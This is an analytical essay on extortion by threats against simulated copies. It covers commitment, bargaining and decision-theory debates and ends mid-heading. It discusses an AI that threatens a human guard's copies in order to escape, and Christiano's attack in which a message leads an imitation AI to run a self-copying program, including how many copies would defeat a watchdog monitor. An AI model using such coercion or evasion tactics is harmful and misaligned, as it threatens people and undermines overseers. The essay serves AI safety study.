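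Political scientist Branislav Slantchev says a commitment must be observable and irreversible. His *National Security Strategy* (2014) mentions the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviets build a device that automatically contaminates the whole atmosphere after any nuclear explosion on their territory, but neglect to tell the Americans about it.

It is hard to make a commitment irreversible. The deposit of 150, which the threatener forfeits if it spares a refusing copy, may not bind it. Once the target has refused, the threatener would pay up to 100 to avoid punishing a thousand copies, and the person holding the deposit gets nothing if it does punish them. Both would gain if the threatener paid, say, 50 to be let off. Schelling noticed this weakness in his own example, where the seller could pay the other party to the bet to release the buyer from it. The forfeit binds the threatener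 only if the person holding the deposit is unavailable or has some reason never to make such deals.

Making the commitment observable is no easier. Schelling says in *The Art of Commitment* that people don't always believe even a true statement of intention, and he considers communicating intentions the hardest part of deterrence. Dave has only a text terminal, so if the AI sent him its source code and a proof that this code always punishes refusal, he couldn't tell whether the AI was running that code. He might not understand the proof, or might miss a flaw the AI had put there on purpose. If the AI plans to punish the copies only after it has escaped by some other means, it can't give even a small demonstration now.

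### Wei Dai's puzzle

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, pointed out when discussing Armstrong's story that Dave could also decline to look at the proof. Someone who would be better off if his opponent couldn't make a commitment has little reason to do the work of verifying one.

Someone replied that the AI could also commit itself to punishing anyone who refused to inspect its code. Wei Dai granted that he would inspect the code if he believed this, but asked how he would come to believe it. Evidence for this second commitment is as hard to provide as evidence for the first, and he could decline to look at that evidence too.

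Checking whether a threatener is really committed helps the target once the threatener's decision is fixed, but a reputation for checking can affect that decision. If 5% of threateners are committed whatever anyone does, and inspection always reveals the truth, the target should check. If it refuses without checking, it loses 10,000 one time in twenty, or 500 on average. If it checks and complies only when the commitment is real, it loses 1,000 one time in twenty, or 50 on average.

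But now threateners can profit by committing themselves, because a target that looks will pay. If more than half of them commit, a target that looks loses more than 500 on average. It would have done better with a known policy of never looking, if that policy kept the share of committed threateners at 5%. Whether the target should look therefore depends on how many threateners would commit themselves only because they expected it to look.

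Schelling gives examples of people who protect themselves by being hard to reach. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. If the law confined all of a kidnapping victim's friends and relatives as soon as the kidnapping happened, ransom might become unprofitable because the kidnapper would have no one to contact, though Schelling admits that this may be impractical. But he adds that disbelief or obstinacy has to come before the threatener commits itself. Being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if nobody can withdraw the threat.

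### Nash's bargaining game

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to cases where the two sides can threaten each other. In the first stage of the game, each side chooses what it will do if they fail to agree. In the second, they bargain, knowing both threats. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get if both carried out their threats.

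Suppose that the target and the threatener measure reward in the same units and can settle on a payment of any size. Without an agreement, the target's copies lose 10,000 and the threatener loses 100. If the target pays x, it gains 10,000 − x compared with no agreement, and the threatener gains x + 100. The product of these gains is largest when they are equal, at x = 4,950. By this standard, a demand for 1,000 is modest. If the target could also threaten to reset the machine, costing the threatener a further 3,000, the payment would fall to 3,450.

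Doubling the number of copies would raise the payment from 4,950 to 9,900. More copies always help the threatener here because both sides accept the solution, so nobody has to carry out a threat. For the same reason, Schelling thought no believable threat was too large.

Nash also assumes that both sides are bound by their threats. Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, build on his model a procedure for any number of players and describe commitment to threats as one of its key features. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original game. A threatener can therefore use Nash's theory to decide how much to demand once it has bound itself and found a target willing to bargain, but not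 to decide whether binding itself is worthwhile when some targets won't bargain at all.

### Selten's chain store

A threatener might hope that its reputation will make up for what it loses by punishing refusers. The economist Reinhard Selten devised a game that shows why this is harder than it seems. A chain has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn, a potential competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town. If the competitor enters, the chain earns 2 by sharing the market or 0 by starting a price war, in which the competitor also earns 0.

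A price war in the first town costs the chain 2. If it frightened off the other nineteen competitors, the chain would gain 57. But in the twentieth town the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it will share the market. Everyone knows this, so a price war in the nineteenth town can't deter the twentieth competitor, and the chain has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town. All twenty competitors enter, and the chain earns 40 instead of the 100 it could have had.

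Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, doesn't think real people would play this way, and he calls the disagreement between plausible behavior and game theory "disturbing." For Trockel (1986), the dispute depends on the credibility of threats. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that deterrence can work if competitors think there is a small chance that the chain prefers to fight. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early on, so that competitors will mistake it for one that prefers to fight. In a later version of the game, the chain may have a way to commit itself, but competitors can't observe the commitment perfectly. Committing then becomes useless, and the paradox returns.

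A threatener that faces twenty guards in turn could try the chain's strategy. Giving up 100 to punish the first guard's copies would be worthwhile if it persuaded even one of the other guards to comply. But the chain's competitors can see a price war, whereas the guards can't see the AI punish copies inside its own machine. The AI would have to publish recordings, and faking these would take fewer resources than punishing anyone. Guards who realise this would learn little from the recordings.

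A more reliable advantage of using copies is that they take few resources to punish. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* says that someone who makes threats must either accept the losses from carrying out the ones that fail or visibly invest in making threats easy to carry out, for example by hiring goons. A threatener that bought better hardware and reduced k from 0.1 to 0.001 would lose only 1 by punishing a thousand copies, and would break even with 0.1% compliance. Its threats would also be easier to believe, because it would have less reason to let refusers off. But it would still gain nothing from a target by punishing it after a refusal.

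### The race to commit first

Schelling imagines a society in which "cross my heart" makes any offer binding. When a buyer and a seller meet in person, whoever says it first wins. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's letter arrives, and then there is no sale. The advantage goes to someone known to be unable to receive messages, because nothing the other writes can deter him.

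A threatener with copies can put itself in a similar position by not looking at the target's policy until it has committed itself to punishing refusers. The target can decide to refuse no matter what the threatener has done. Each hopes the other will look and adapt. If neither does, the copies lose 10,000 and the threatener loses 100.

Slantchev works through a simpler case in which two countries each choose whether to escalate a crisis. If only one escalates, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither does, both get 0, and if both do, both get −5. In one equilibrium, each escalates 20% of the time, so both escalate 4% of the time and each gets −0.2 on average. A country that first visibly makes itself unable to back down gets 1, because the other then does better by giving way. But if both do this without seeing the other do it, both get −5.

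In the simulation threat, committing is riskier for the target than for the threatener. The threatener risks 100 to gain 1,000, so it should commit to punishing refusal unless it thinks there is more than a 91% chance that the target has irrevocably decided to refuse. A target that commits to refusing may save 1,000, but if the threatener doesn't notice in time, the target loses 9,000 more than it would have by complying. If the threatener is otherwise sure to commit, the target should commit to refusing only if it is more than 90% confident that the threatener will notice in time.

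With a million copies, the threatener should hold back if it thinks there is even a 1% chance that the target has already committed to refusing, while the target should commit only if it is 99.99% confident that the threatener will notice. A larger threat therefore makes both sides more reluctant to commit. Schelling thought that knowing the danger of both sides committing at once would itself discourage people from doing so.

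The target may have an advantage because the threatener can read its program and see any commitment in it, while the target usually can't read the threatener's. *Factors of extortion scenarios* reports an argument that this kind of asymmetry benefits the side that is worse at prediction, because that side can make commitments that the other can verify. But the asymmetry helps the target only if the threatener reads the target's program before committing itself. According to the same source, there is no obvious solution when each side can perfectly simulate the other. The target's refusal might leave the threatener no reason to try, or the threatener's commitment might give the target a reason to comply.

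If both sides have already committed themselves, they would both like a way out. Schelling warns that they may still fail to find one, because different ways of undoing the commitments lead to different outcomes, and they disagree about which to choose.

### Threateners that never look

Some threateners don't consider individual targets. Ransomware senders threaten everyone alike, and because each refusal costs them almost nothing, they can profit even if only a small share of victims pay.

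A blind threatener that has to pay for its punishments needs more compliance, but a single target still has almost no influence over it. In the example, if it threatens 1,000 targets and 100 comply, it collects 100,000, spends 90,000 punishing copies of the other 900, and keeps 10,000. Each target that switches from complying to refusing costs it 1,100. If nine switch, it still makes 100 and carries on, while each of the nine loses 9,000 more than it would have by complying. If a tenth switches, the threatener loses 1,000 overall and has no reason to try again.

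Each target would therefore prefer that others refuse in its place. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public good that benefits everyone but that each agent is tempted to leave to others. Collective refusal is easier if the hundred compliers all run the same program, because a single change of policy then makes them all refuse.

A threatener that could tell which targets always refuse would save 100 on each one it spared. But if the other targets learned that some refusers had escaped punishment, they might expect to escape too, and fewer of them would comply. Consider a prosecutor who threatens every suspect with a long list of charges and drops most of them for anyone who pleads guilty. She may know that a particular suspect will never plead guilty and still pursue every charge to keep the others afraid. Whether stubborn targets can escape threats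 therefore depends partly on whether the other targets can tell why the stubborn ones were spared.

### Giving in some of the time

A target can give in with a probability just low enough to make the threat unprofitable, rather than always complying or always refusing.

The idea comes from Yudkowsky's answer to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the second player thinks $5 each is fair but is offered $4. If she accepts with probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer, who would keep $6, gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he would do better to propose an even split. She still gets her $4 most of the time. If he offers her $1 and keeps $9, she accepts with probability slightly below 5/9.

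A later proposal, not Yudkowsky's own, extends this rule to threats. The target gives in to a committed threatener with a probability p just below the break-even share, which is about 9% in the example. If p is exactly 9%, the threatener gains 90 on average from compliance and loses 91 on average from punishing, so it would have done better not to threaten.

This doesn't help the target much if the threatener has committed itself anyway. The target's instances lose 9,190 on average, compared with 10,000 if it always refused. But with a million copies, the target can comply 99% of the time and still leave the threatener with an average loss of 10. This reduces the target's average loss from 10 million to about 101,000. The larger the threat, the more often the target can comply without making the threat worthwhile.

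A threatener that doesn't intend to punish anyone can exploit this policy. A bluffer loses nothing when the target refuses, so if the target gives in 9% of the time, each bluff is worth 90 on average. A testing threatener can do just as well if the target's random choice comes from a formula that its copies share, because it can check a copy's choice first and send the threat only if the copy complies. The target should therefore give in at random only when it can see that the threatener is committed to punishing refusal. This leads back to Wei Dai's puzzle, because the target now has to inspect a commitment it would prefer didn't exist.

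The target also has to know how much the threatener loses by punishing. If it thinks k is 0.1 when it is really 0.01, giving in 9% of the time leaves the threatener with an average profit of about 81. The highest safe probability of giving in at the true value of k is about 1%. Under the proposal that extends Yudkowsky's rule to threats, a target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should refuse. As the threatener's loss from punishing shrinks, the safe probability falls toward zero.

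## Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

A target can have good reasons to adopt a policy of refusing and still have doubts when it reads the message. Suppose that 5% of the threateners it might meet are committed and the rest are testing threateners, and that the target adds up the rewards of all its instances. If it has to choose one answer before the message arrives and stick to it, it should refuse, because refusing loses 500 on average and complying loses 1,000.

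A causal decision theorist can argue that a target whose policy is to refuse should comply once the threat has arrived. Against such a target, a testing threatener shows the message to one trial copy and gives up, while a committed threatener shows it to the original and a thousand copies. If the target counts every possible reader equally, it should be about 98% confident that its threatener is committed. In that case it is almost certainly a copy, and it expects to lose about 10 by refusing and about 1 by complying. If the threatener is only testing, the target is a trial copy, and complying only leads the threatener to threaten the original, which will refuse anyway.

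An updateless decision theorist replies that the trial copy can follow this argument too. If the argument persuades the copy, it will also persuade the original, and the target will lose 1,000 to each testing threatener that would otherwise have left it alone. When the target chose its policy, it already knew that it might read such a message.

### A blackmail letter

Most of the published debate concerns a simpler threat that involves no copies. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want to lose $1,000,000, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. When it starts, the program sends the victim a letter.

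A causal agent that receives the letter pays. The program is already running, so the agent can lose either $1,000 or $1,000,000.

An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses to pay, even after the letter has arrived. It considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave the answer "refuse" to letters of this kind. The blackmailer based her prediction on that procedure, so she would have predicted a refusal and not run the program. The agent is therefore comparing a loss of $1,000 if it pays with almost certainly never getting a letter if it refuses.

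Whether the agent refuses depends partly on how often the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer. If she does so 0.09% of the time, refusers lose an average of $900 and payers always lose $1,000, so the agent refuses. If her error rate is above 0.1%, the agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which it would pay, but this seems to be a slip, since refusers would then lose only $110 on average.) A committed threatener affects the calculation in the same way as the blackmailer's errors, because agents that refuse are harmed in both cases.

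When the error rate is 0.09%, a refuser who receives the letter knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, but they point out that a causal agent would gladly pay beforehand to bind itself to refuse, while a functional agent does not need to bind itself and does not want to switch to causal reasoning when the letter comes.

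### Good dispositions and good choices

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version of the case, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible, and you are certain you'll never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. He argues that people who refuse may seldom be blackmailed, but you already have been, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

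Schwarz doesn't deny that it can be useful to be someone who refuses. On the standard view, this is one of the situations in which it is better to be irrational, because the disposition to refuse is good to have even though it leads to a bad choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for their theory mainly on the grounds that its followers do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. With an error rate of 0.09%, their own example shows what he means:

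| | People who pay | People who refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| letters received per million people | 1,000,000 | 900 |
| loss to each person who gets a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| average loss per person | $1,000 | $900 |

Refusers do slightly better on average, but among people who have received a letter, payers do a thousand times better.

A commenter called artifax replied that Schwarz was relying on cases that are either impossible or rare. Someone who refuses gets a letter only if the blackmailer errs, and even then too few refusers get letters to cancel the advantage of refusing. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer, and he agreed that selfish refusers often do better across a whole population. But he thought it was better to compare how agents do in a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. He admitted that he couldn't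 prove this was the right test.

Schwarz also suggests building a causal agent with enough pride that it would rather suffer than submit, so that it resists blackmail without needing a new decision theory. In the running example, a little pride would be enough, because the copies would have it too. If pride made giving in 9 worse for every instance, the instances would together lose 10,009 by complying and 10,000 by refusing. But a threatener that can read the target's program can find out how proud the target is and make the punishment harsher.

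Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the complaint that their agent is deluded, because it acts as though it could control a mathematical function or an event in its past. They reply that a deterministic causal agent is no better off, because it will only ever take one action but chooses by imagining that it takes others. Schwarz thinks the two cases differ, because supposing that a function gives an output it doesn't give means supposing something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians usually do this to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. Nobody has a good account of which consequences the agent should keep and which it should ignore.

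The two sides also disagree about which tests are fair. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that functional decision theory does at least as well as its rivals when the outcome depends on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand. Their claim doesn't cover, for example, a mind reader who gives a million dollars to anyone who follows a rival theory. They concede that fairness is hard to define precisely. Suppose a game punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an agent who follows functional decision theory. The outcome depends only on actions, yet such an agent can never win. Schwarz adds that causal decision theorists could call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the player's winnings depend on what is already in the box.

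### A box with a bomb in it

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case that makes functional decision theory's advice look much worse. You have to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you if you take that box, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who is almost never wrong put the bomb in the left box because she predicted you would take the right one. If she had predicted you would take the left box, she would have left it empty. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because an agent that takes it nearly always finds it empty and saves $100.

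*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* replies that critics overlook that the predictor and the agent compute the same function, so one can't imagine the agent choosing differently without also imagining a different prediction. This explains why FDT recommends the left box. But it won't persuade anyone who shares Schwarz's view of blackmail, that how you came to face a choice is generally irrelevant to which option is right.

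The bomb case changes if the predictor worked by running a copy of you that also saw a bomb in the left box. You might then be that copy, in which case taking the left box would cause the predictor to leave the real left box empty. Someone who cared about the real person would therefore have a causal reason to take it. Someone who cared only about herself wouldn't, because she would gain nothing if she were the copy and die if she were real.

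A commenter, dxu, made a similar point about blackmail, suggesting that the person reading the letter might be a hypothetical version of you in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was the real version of himself, and that nothing he did could make him merely hypothetical. This is a good answer if the blackmailer has only thought about him, but it is less convincing if she has run an exact copy that is reading the same letter, because on Elga's account he then can't be sure he isn't the copy.

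### When the news is bad

Evidential decision theory also recommends paying the blackmailer. Once the letter has arrived, paying is a sign that the agent will lose $1,000, and refusing is a sign that it will lose $1,000,000. The agent has already taken the letter into account, so it no longer considers the possibility that it never received one.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes another message that gets money only from evidential agents. An AI that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher can predict the AI perfectly and finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher sends the AI a message explaining the scheme and asking for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't.

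Once the AI has the message, paying would mean that there is no scandal, so an evidential agent pays. But the researcher hasn't threatened anything, since the scandal has already either happened or not, and paying can't change that. A causal agent refuses for this reason. A functional agent also refuses, because it sees that its policy affects in which cases the message arrives but not whether there is a scandal. An AI that pays in response to such messages loses an average of $100.2 million, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

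Causal decision theory gives the better result here, but it can lose money in other cases. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses $0.25 on average. But a causal buyer assumes his choice doesn't affect the contents. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so he must think that at least one of them has at least a 50% chance of containing $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more, so he pays $1 for it.

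Defenders of causal decision theory often say that a Newcomb predictor offers rational people worse options. That defence doesn't work for the box-buying example, because the buyer could have walked away without losing anything. The example is therefore a problem for causal decision theory. But it doesn't show that a blackmail victim should refuse to pay, because the victim can't walk away without loss once the program is running. An evidential agent, for instance, would decline both boxes and still pay the blackmailer.

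### The stolen source code

An agent that knows blackmail may be coming could rewrite itself so that it will never pay. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which a causal agent has the chance to do this and declines.

An honest researcher has acquired a wealthy AI's original source code and written a virus that would cost her and the AI $150 million each. Once she releases the virus, the AI can disable it only by paying her $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay. After she gets the code, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself.

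It ought to take it. The researcher can work out from the original code that an AI of this kind would rewrite itself and refuse to pay, so she would leave the virus alone. But the causal agent thinks about the *simulated* AI in her prediction as a separate agent whose choice is already out of its hands. It sees four possibilities:

| | The simulated AI rewrites itself | The simulated AI doesn't |
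| --- | --- | --- |
| the real AI rewrites itself | no virus, no loss | virus, loses $150 million |
| the real AI doesn't | no virus, no loss | virus, loses $100 million |

Whatever the simulated AI does, the real one does at least as well by not rewriting itself. If it is sure that the simulated AI won't rewrite itself either, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone else from making the change. But the two AIs run the same program and will make the same choice, so only the top left and bottom right results can happen. By not rewriting itself, the AI therefore loses $100 million when it could have lost nothing.

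Like the players in the token game from *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, the AI mistakenly treats its copies' choices as independent of its own. It doesn't regard this as a mistake, so it has no reason to correct it. Soares and Fallenstein add that choosing a policy before making any observations isn't enough. An agent that does this but still considers only physical causes will pay, because it doesn't see how its policy could influence a prediction made from old code. The agent also has to recognise that its program gives the same output wherever it runs.

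Their AI is certain that it is the real one. Suppose instead that the researcher actually runs the original program, in surroundings that it can't tell from the real ones, and that the AI cares only about the real AI's money. It expects the other instance not to rewrite itself. If it is the simulated AI, rewriting itself will cause the researcher to abandon the virus, which saves the real AI $100 million. If it is the real one, rewriting itself will add $50 million to its losses. If it considers both equally likely, rewriting itself saves the real AI $25 million on average, so it does so for purely causal reasons.

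### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor proves a general version of this in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. UDT is updateless decision theory, and CDT is causal decision theory. SIA is the *self-indication assumption*, which the target followed at the start of this section when it counted every possible reader equally. Under this rule, when an agent makes an observation, the probability it gives to each situation it could be in is proportional to the number of times it should expect to be in that situation.

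An *environment* in Taylor's sense begins in some state. In each state the agent observes something and acts, and the next state depends on its action and possibly on chance. This continues until the environment reaches a final state, which has a value for the agent. The environment is *memoryless* if the agent can base its action only on what it observes at that moment. It is *Cartesian* if a clean boundary separates the agent from the rest of the world. Anyone who predicts the agent can do so only by running a copy of it, and the copy's decision counts as another decision by the same agent.

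Let F(s) be the number of times the agent expects to be in state s under its current policy. Let Q(s, a) be the value it expects if it takes action a in that state this once and follows its policy at all other times. A causal agent that uses the self-indication assumption is content with its policy if, for each observation, every action it might take gives the highest possible total of

F(s) × Q(s, a),

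added up over all the states in which it could be making that observation.

Taylor shows that the best policy always passes this test. Suppose a policy fails it, so that on some observation the agent sometimes takes action b even though action a has a higher total. Shifting a very small amount of probability from b to a would raise the policy's expected value by that amount multiplied by the difference between the two totals, so the policy can't have been the best one.

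The converse is false, as the example of a forgetful driver shows. Her road has two identical exits, and at the second she won't remember whether she has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1 to her, leaving at the second 0, and driving past both 2. Suppose her policy is to leave. She then never reaches the second exit, so she can be sure she is at the first. If she drove on just this once, she would leave at the second exit and get 0. A causal reasoner therefore sticks with leaving and gets 1, though a policy of driving on would get her 2. Taylor compares this to a game in which two partners do badly because each would make things worse by changing strategy alone.

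### Two stable answers to one threat

A modified version of the running example shows what Taylor's theorem implies for extortion, though she doesn't apply it to extortion and the example isn't hers. A threatener runs one test copy. If the copy refuses, the threatener stops. If the copy complies, the threatener commits to punishing refusal and sends the same message to the original and N further copies. The target cares about the total reward of all its instances.

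| The target's policy | Who reads the message | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| refuse | the test copy | 0 |
| comply | the test copy, the original and N further copies | −D = −1,000 |

Refusing is clearly better, and a causal agent whose policy is to refuse has no reason to change. Under that policy, only the test copy reads the message, so the agent knows that it is the test copy. If it complied just this once, the threatener would send the other messages. The original and the further copies would all refuse, and the copies would lose N × L, or 10,000.

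Now suppose that the agent's policy is to comply. It has an equal chance of being any of N + 2 readers. If it is the test copy, refusing would end the whole affair and save D. If it is the original, refusing would also save D. If it is one of the further copies, refusing would lose L. Taking all the readers together, a single refusal is a change for the worse when

N × L > 2D.

With a thousand further copies, the agent expects to lose about 8 by refusing, so it keeps complying. It would start to refuse if there were fewer than 200 of them. An agent that considers only whether to change its answer this once can therefore lose 1,000 repeatedly when it could have lost nothing.

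Gradual change doesn't help either. Suppose that each instance makes its own random choice and complies with probability p. The expected total is then

−p × (p × D + (1 − p) × N × L).

| How often each instance complies | Expected total |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | −1,000 |
| 90% | −1,710 |
| 56% | −2,778 |
| 25% | −1,938 |
| 0% | 0 |

An agent that always complies would have to get much worse results before it got better ones. It can find the better policy only by comparing the two policies as wholes, as an updateless agent does.

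An evidential agent also refuses in this example, although it pays in the blackmail case. It takes its own answer as a sign of what all the other instances do. If it refuses, it must be the test copy, and the total is 0. If it complies, they all comply, and the total is −1,000. The cases differ because some instance reads this message whatever the target's policy is, so reading it doesn't rule out the good outcome, whereas reading the blackmail letter does.

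A commenter on Taylor's post gives a general argument for this. Suppose an evidential agent starts with the ordinary probability of each possible history and divides it equally among the instances in that history that make the same observation. The agent also assumes that all of those instances will choose as it does. Summing over the instances cancels the division, so the agent chooses the action that is best as a policy for everyone who makes that observation.

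### Does the theorem settle the dispute?

The target at the start of this section looks like a counterexample to Taylor's theorem. With 5% of threateners committed, refusing was the better policy, but a causal agent using the self-indication assumption wanted to comply.

The theorem is about the best of all policies, including random ones. Suppose every instance makes its own random choice, and a testing threatener goes ahead if its one trial copy complies. The target does best by complying about 24% of the time. It then loses about 447 on average, compared with 500 if it always refuses. At that rate, the causal agent expects the same result from complying as from refusing, so it has no objection to the policy. The two theories disagree about this threat only if the target's instances can't randomize independently, for instance because they would all draw the same "random" numbers.

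They can also disagree when nobody runs a copy. Suppose instead that the blackmailer made her prediction by running an exact copy of her victim and showing it the letter. A victim whose policy is to refuse then has a causal reason to keep refusing, because anyone who reads the letter must be the copy, and paying would cause the blackmailer to start the program. But a victim whose policy is to pay also has a reason to keep paying, because refusing would save $1,000 if he is the copy but cost him another $999,000 if he is real.

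If the blackmailer relies on knowing her victim well instead of simulating him, no copy reads the letter, so the victim can be sure he is real. Taylor's theorem then gives a causal reasoner no reason to refuse. Taylor says it isn't clear how to extend her analysis to cases without a clean boundary between the agent and the world, such as when the agent simulates its own predictor.

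## Can a trained AI system be moved by such a threat?

The targets discussed so far read a threat and apply a decision theory to it, but developers usually train AI systems on examples and rewards instead. A trained system may respond to a threat in a way that nobody chose and that fits no decision theory. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has described two ways such a system might come to comply. In one, an attacker runs copies of the system and gives them false feedback. In the other, somebody repeatedly punishes the system without ever announcing a threat. Both are theoretical arguments about idealised systems.

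### A program that replaces the user

In Arbital's *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, Christiano imagines an AI, A, that manages a user's computer by predicting what the user would do and doing the same. On a random 1% of occasions, the user makes the decision and A copies it. A seems very safe because it never does anything its user wouldn't.

A reads a message telling it to run a program, P, which makes N copies of A, each starting from A's current state. Whenever a copy would consult the user, another program, X, answers instead, and X's answer to this message is to tell the copy to run P. The message adds that a similar attack may already have succeeded, in which case the computer is already running P.

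A real user would throw the message away, but the user of a copy inside P is X, who would run P. So to predict what its user will decide, A has to estimate how likely it is to be inside P.

Let ε be the chance that an earlier attack has already started P, and let p be the chance that A starts it. P stays off only if there was no earlier attack and A discards the message, so the chance that P runs is

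1 − (1 − ε)(1 − p) = ε + p − εp.

Suppose that A follows Elga's indifference principle. If P runs, A is one of N + 1 instances, and N of them are copies. A therefore expects X's judgment with probability (ε + p − εp) × N/(N + 1). Since A imitates whatever it expects from its user, this is also the probability that it runs P, so it must equal p. Solving for p gives

p = εN/(1 + εN).

If ε is 1 in 10,000, A runs P half the time when there are 10,000 copies and 99% of the time when there are a million. This is why N has to be far above 1/ε.

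A might instead use the self-indication assumption and compare the expected number of instances inside P with the single instance outside. This creates a feedback loop. If P would make 1,000 copies and A begins by assuming it will discard the message, the expected number of copies is 0.1, so A thinks there is a 9% chance that it is inside P. But an A that runs P 9% of the time should expect about 91 copies, which raises the chance to 99%. The chance settles at about 99.9%.

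| Number of copies (ε = 1 in 10,000) | Chance of running P under the indifference principle | Chance of running P under the self-indication assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 99.9999% |

Christiano mentions a further possibility, which is that A doesn't care about simulations at all and discards the message.

These figures assume that A chooses each action with the probability it predicts its user would. If A instead always does what its user would most probably do, both discarding the message and running P are stable under the indifference principle. An A that discards the message has almost no chance of being inside P and so keeps discarding it, while an A that runs P is almost certainly inside P and so keeps running it. Under the self-indication assumption, discarding is stable only if N is less than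 1/ε.

### False feedback instead of punishment

A complies because it makes a wrong prediction about its user, not because anyone threatens it with low reward. It would comply even if it had no preferences about what happened to its copies. Christiano's attack therefore has no equivalent of L, the severity of the punishment, so the attacker can only add copies, whereas a threatener can make up for a target's doubts by punishing each copy more harshly.

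ε plays the part of q, the probability of a committed threatener, which has to exceed D/(N × L) before a target complies. A is more likely than not to run P if ε is above 1/N, or at a much lower ε under the self-indication assumption. In both cases, a larger N makes up for a smaller probability.

The attack also doesn't require anyone to be willing to punish refusers for no gain. X gives every copy the same answer because its author wrote it that way. If A complies, A itself starts the copies on its user's hardware. The attacker doesn't need to know A's program or state, because the computer that runs P already stores both.

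But ε is above zero only if somebody is willing to break into computers like A's and start P there without A's help. If A were certain that nobody had done this, discarding the message would be a consistent answer under either way of counting.

Christiano adds that distant actors or a future civilization could run the copies instead, and he thinks their lack of contact with A would make little quantitative difference. This seems right under the self-indication assumption. Under the indifference principle, whether he is right depends on whether A's answer affects how likely the copies are to exist. If the simulators run the copies regardless of what A does, A's chance of being a copy can't exceed ε, however many they run. A system that only imitates its user would then almost always discard the message, though a system that feared a severe enough punishment might still comply.

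### Christiano's remedies

A's developers could try to protect it from such threats by training it to assume that everything is as it seems. They could run many copies of A on other machines, delete them later, and train A to predict that it is on the "real" computer even when most of its copies aren't. They could also reset A to earlier states during training, always returning it eventually to its real history, so that it learned to ignore replays. But A might learn a slightly different rule, such as "I am an instance that nobody will erase", which an attacker could exploit. An attacker with enough computing power could also simulate A's whole training, including the "real" computer.

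Developers could instead define the user's judgment by a program, such as a brain emulation, so that A no longer had to wonder whose judgment it was receiving. But if the program took too much computation to run often, A would have to predict its output and understand the code well enough to know that no simulator had altered it.

Sharing feedback across many systems would limit the damage. If a million systems read the message at once and each had a 1% chance of consulting its user, about 10,000 users would reject it immediately. The other systems could learn from these corrections that real people were still supplying the feedback. Christiano mainly worries that some systems might change their own future behavior before the corrections arrived. He suggests slowing any potentially catastrophic action enough for the corrections to arrive first.

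Developers could also add a watchdog, a second system that alerts the user whenever it sees at least a one in a million chance that the user would judge an action to be a critical failure. The watchdog may suspect that it is in a simulation, but it only needs to assign a one in a million chance to being outside one to raise the alert. Suppose that ε is 1 in 10,000, that the watchdog uses the self-indication assumption, and that alerting the real user always stops the real A from running P. The attacker would then need about ten billion copies to keep the watchdog from raising the alert. Christiano is less sure whether constant monitoring would be affordable, or whether anyone can train a watchdog this cautious.

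He puts most hope in understanding how the system reasons. A human assistant who predicts what her boss wants doesn't usually ask whether her boss is real. If developers could see that an AI was asking this, they could train it not to, or build it to imitate its user even though it understood that it might be a copy.

Christiano thinks the problem is "probably not a deal-breaker" for systems that imitate their users. He sees no reliable way to rule it out, but expects people in the future to find one. He also expects early warning, because even fairly weak reasoners should make this mistake. He doesn't think the problem justifies large changes in research priorities.

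### Punishment without a threat

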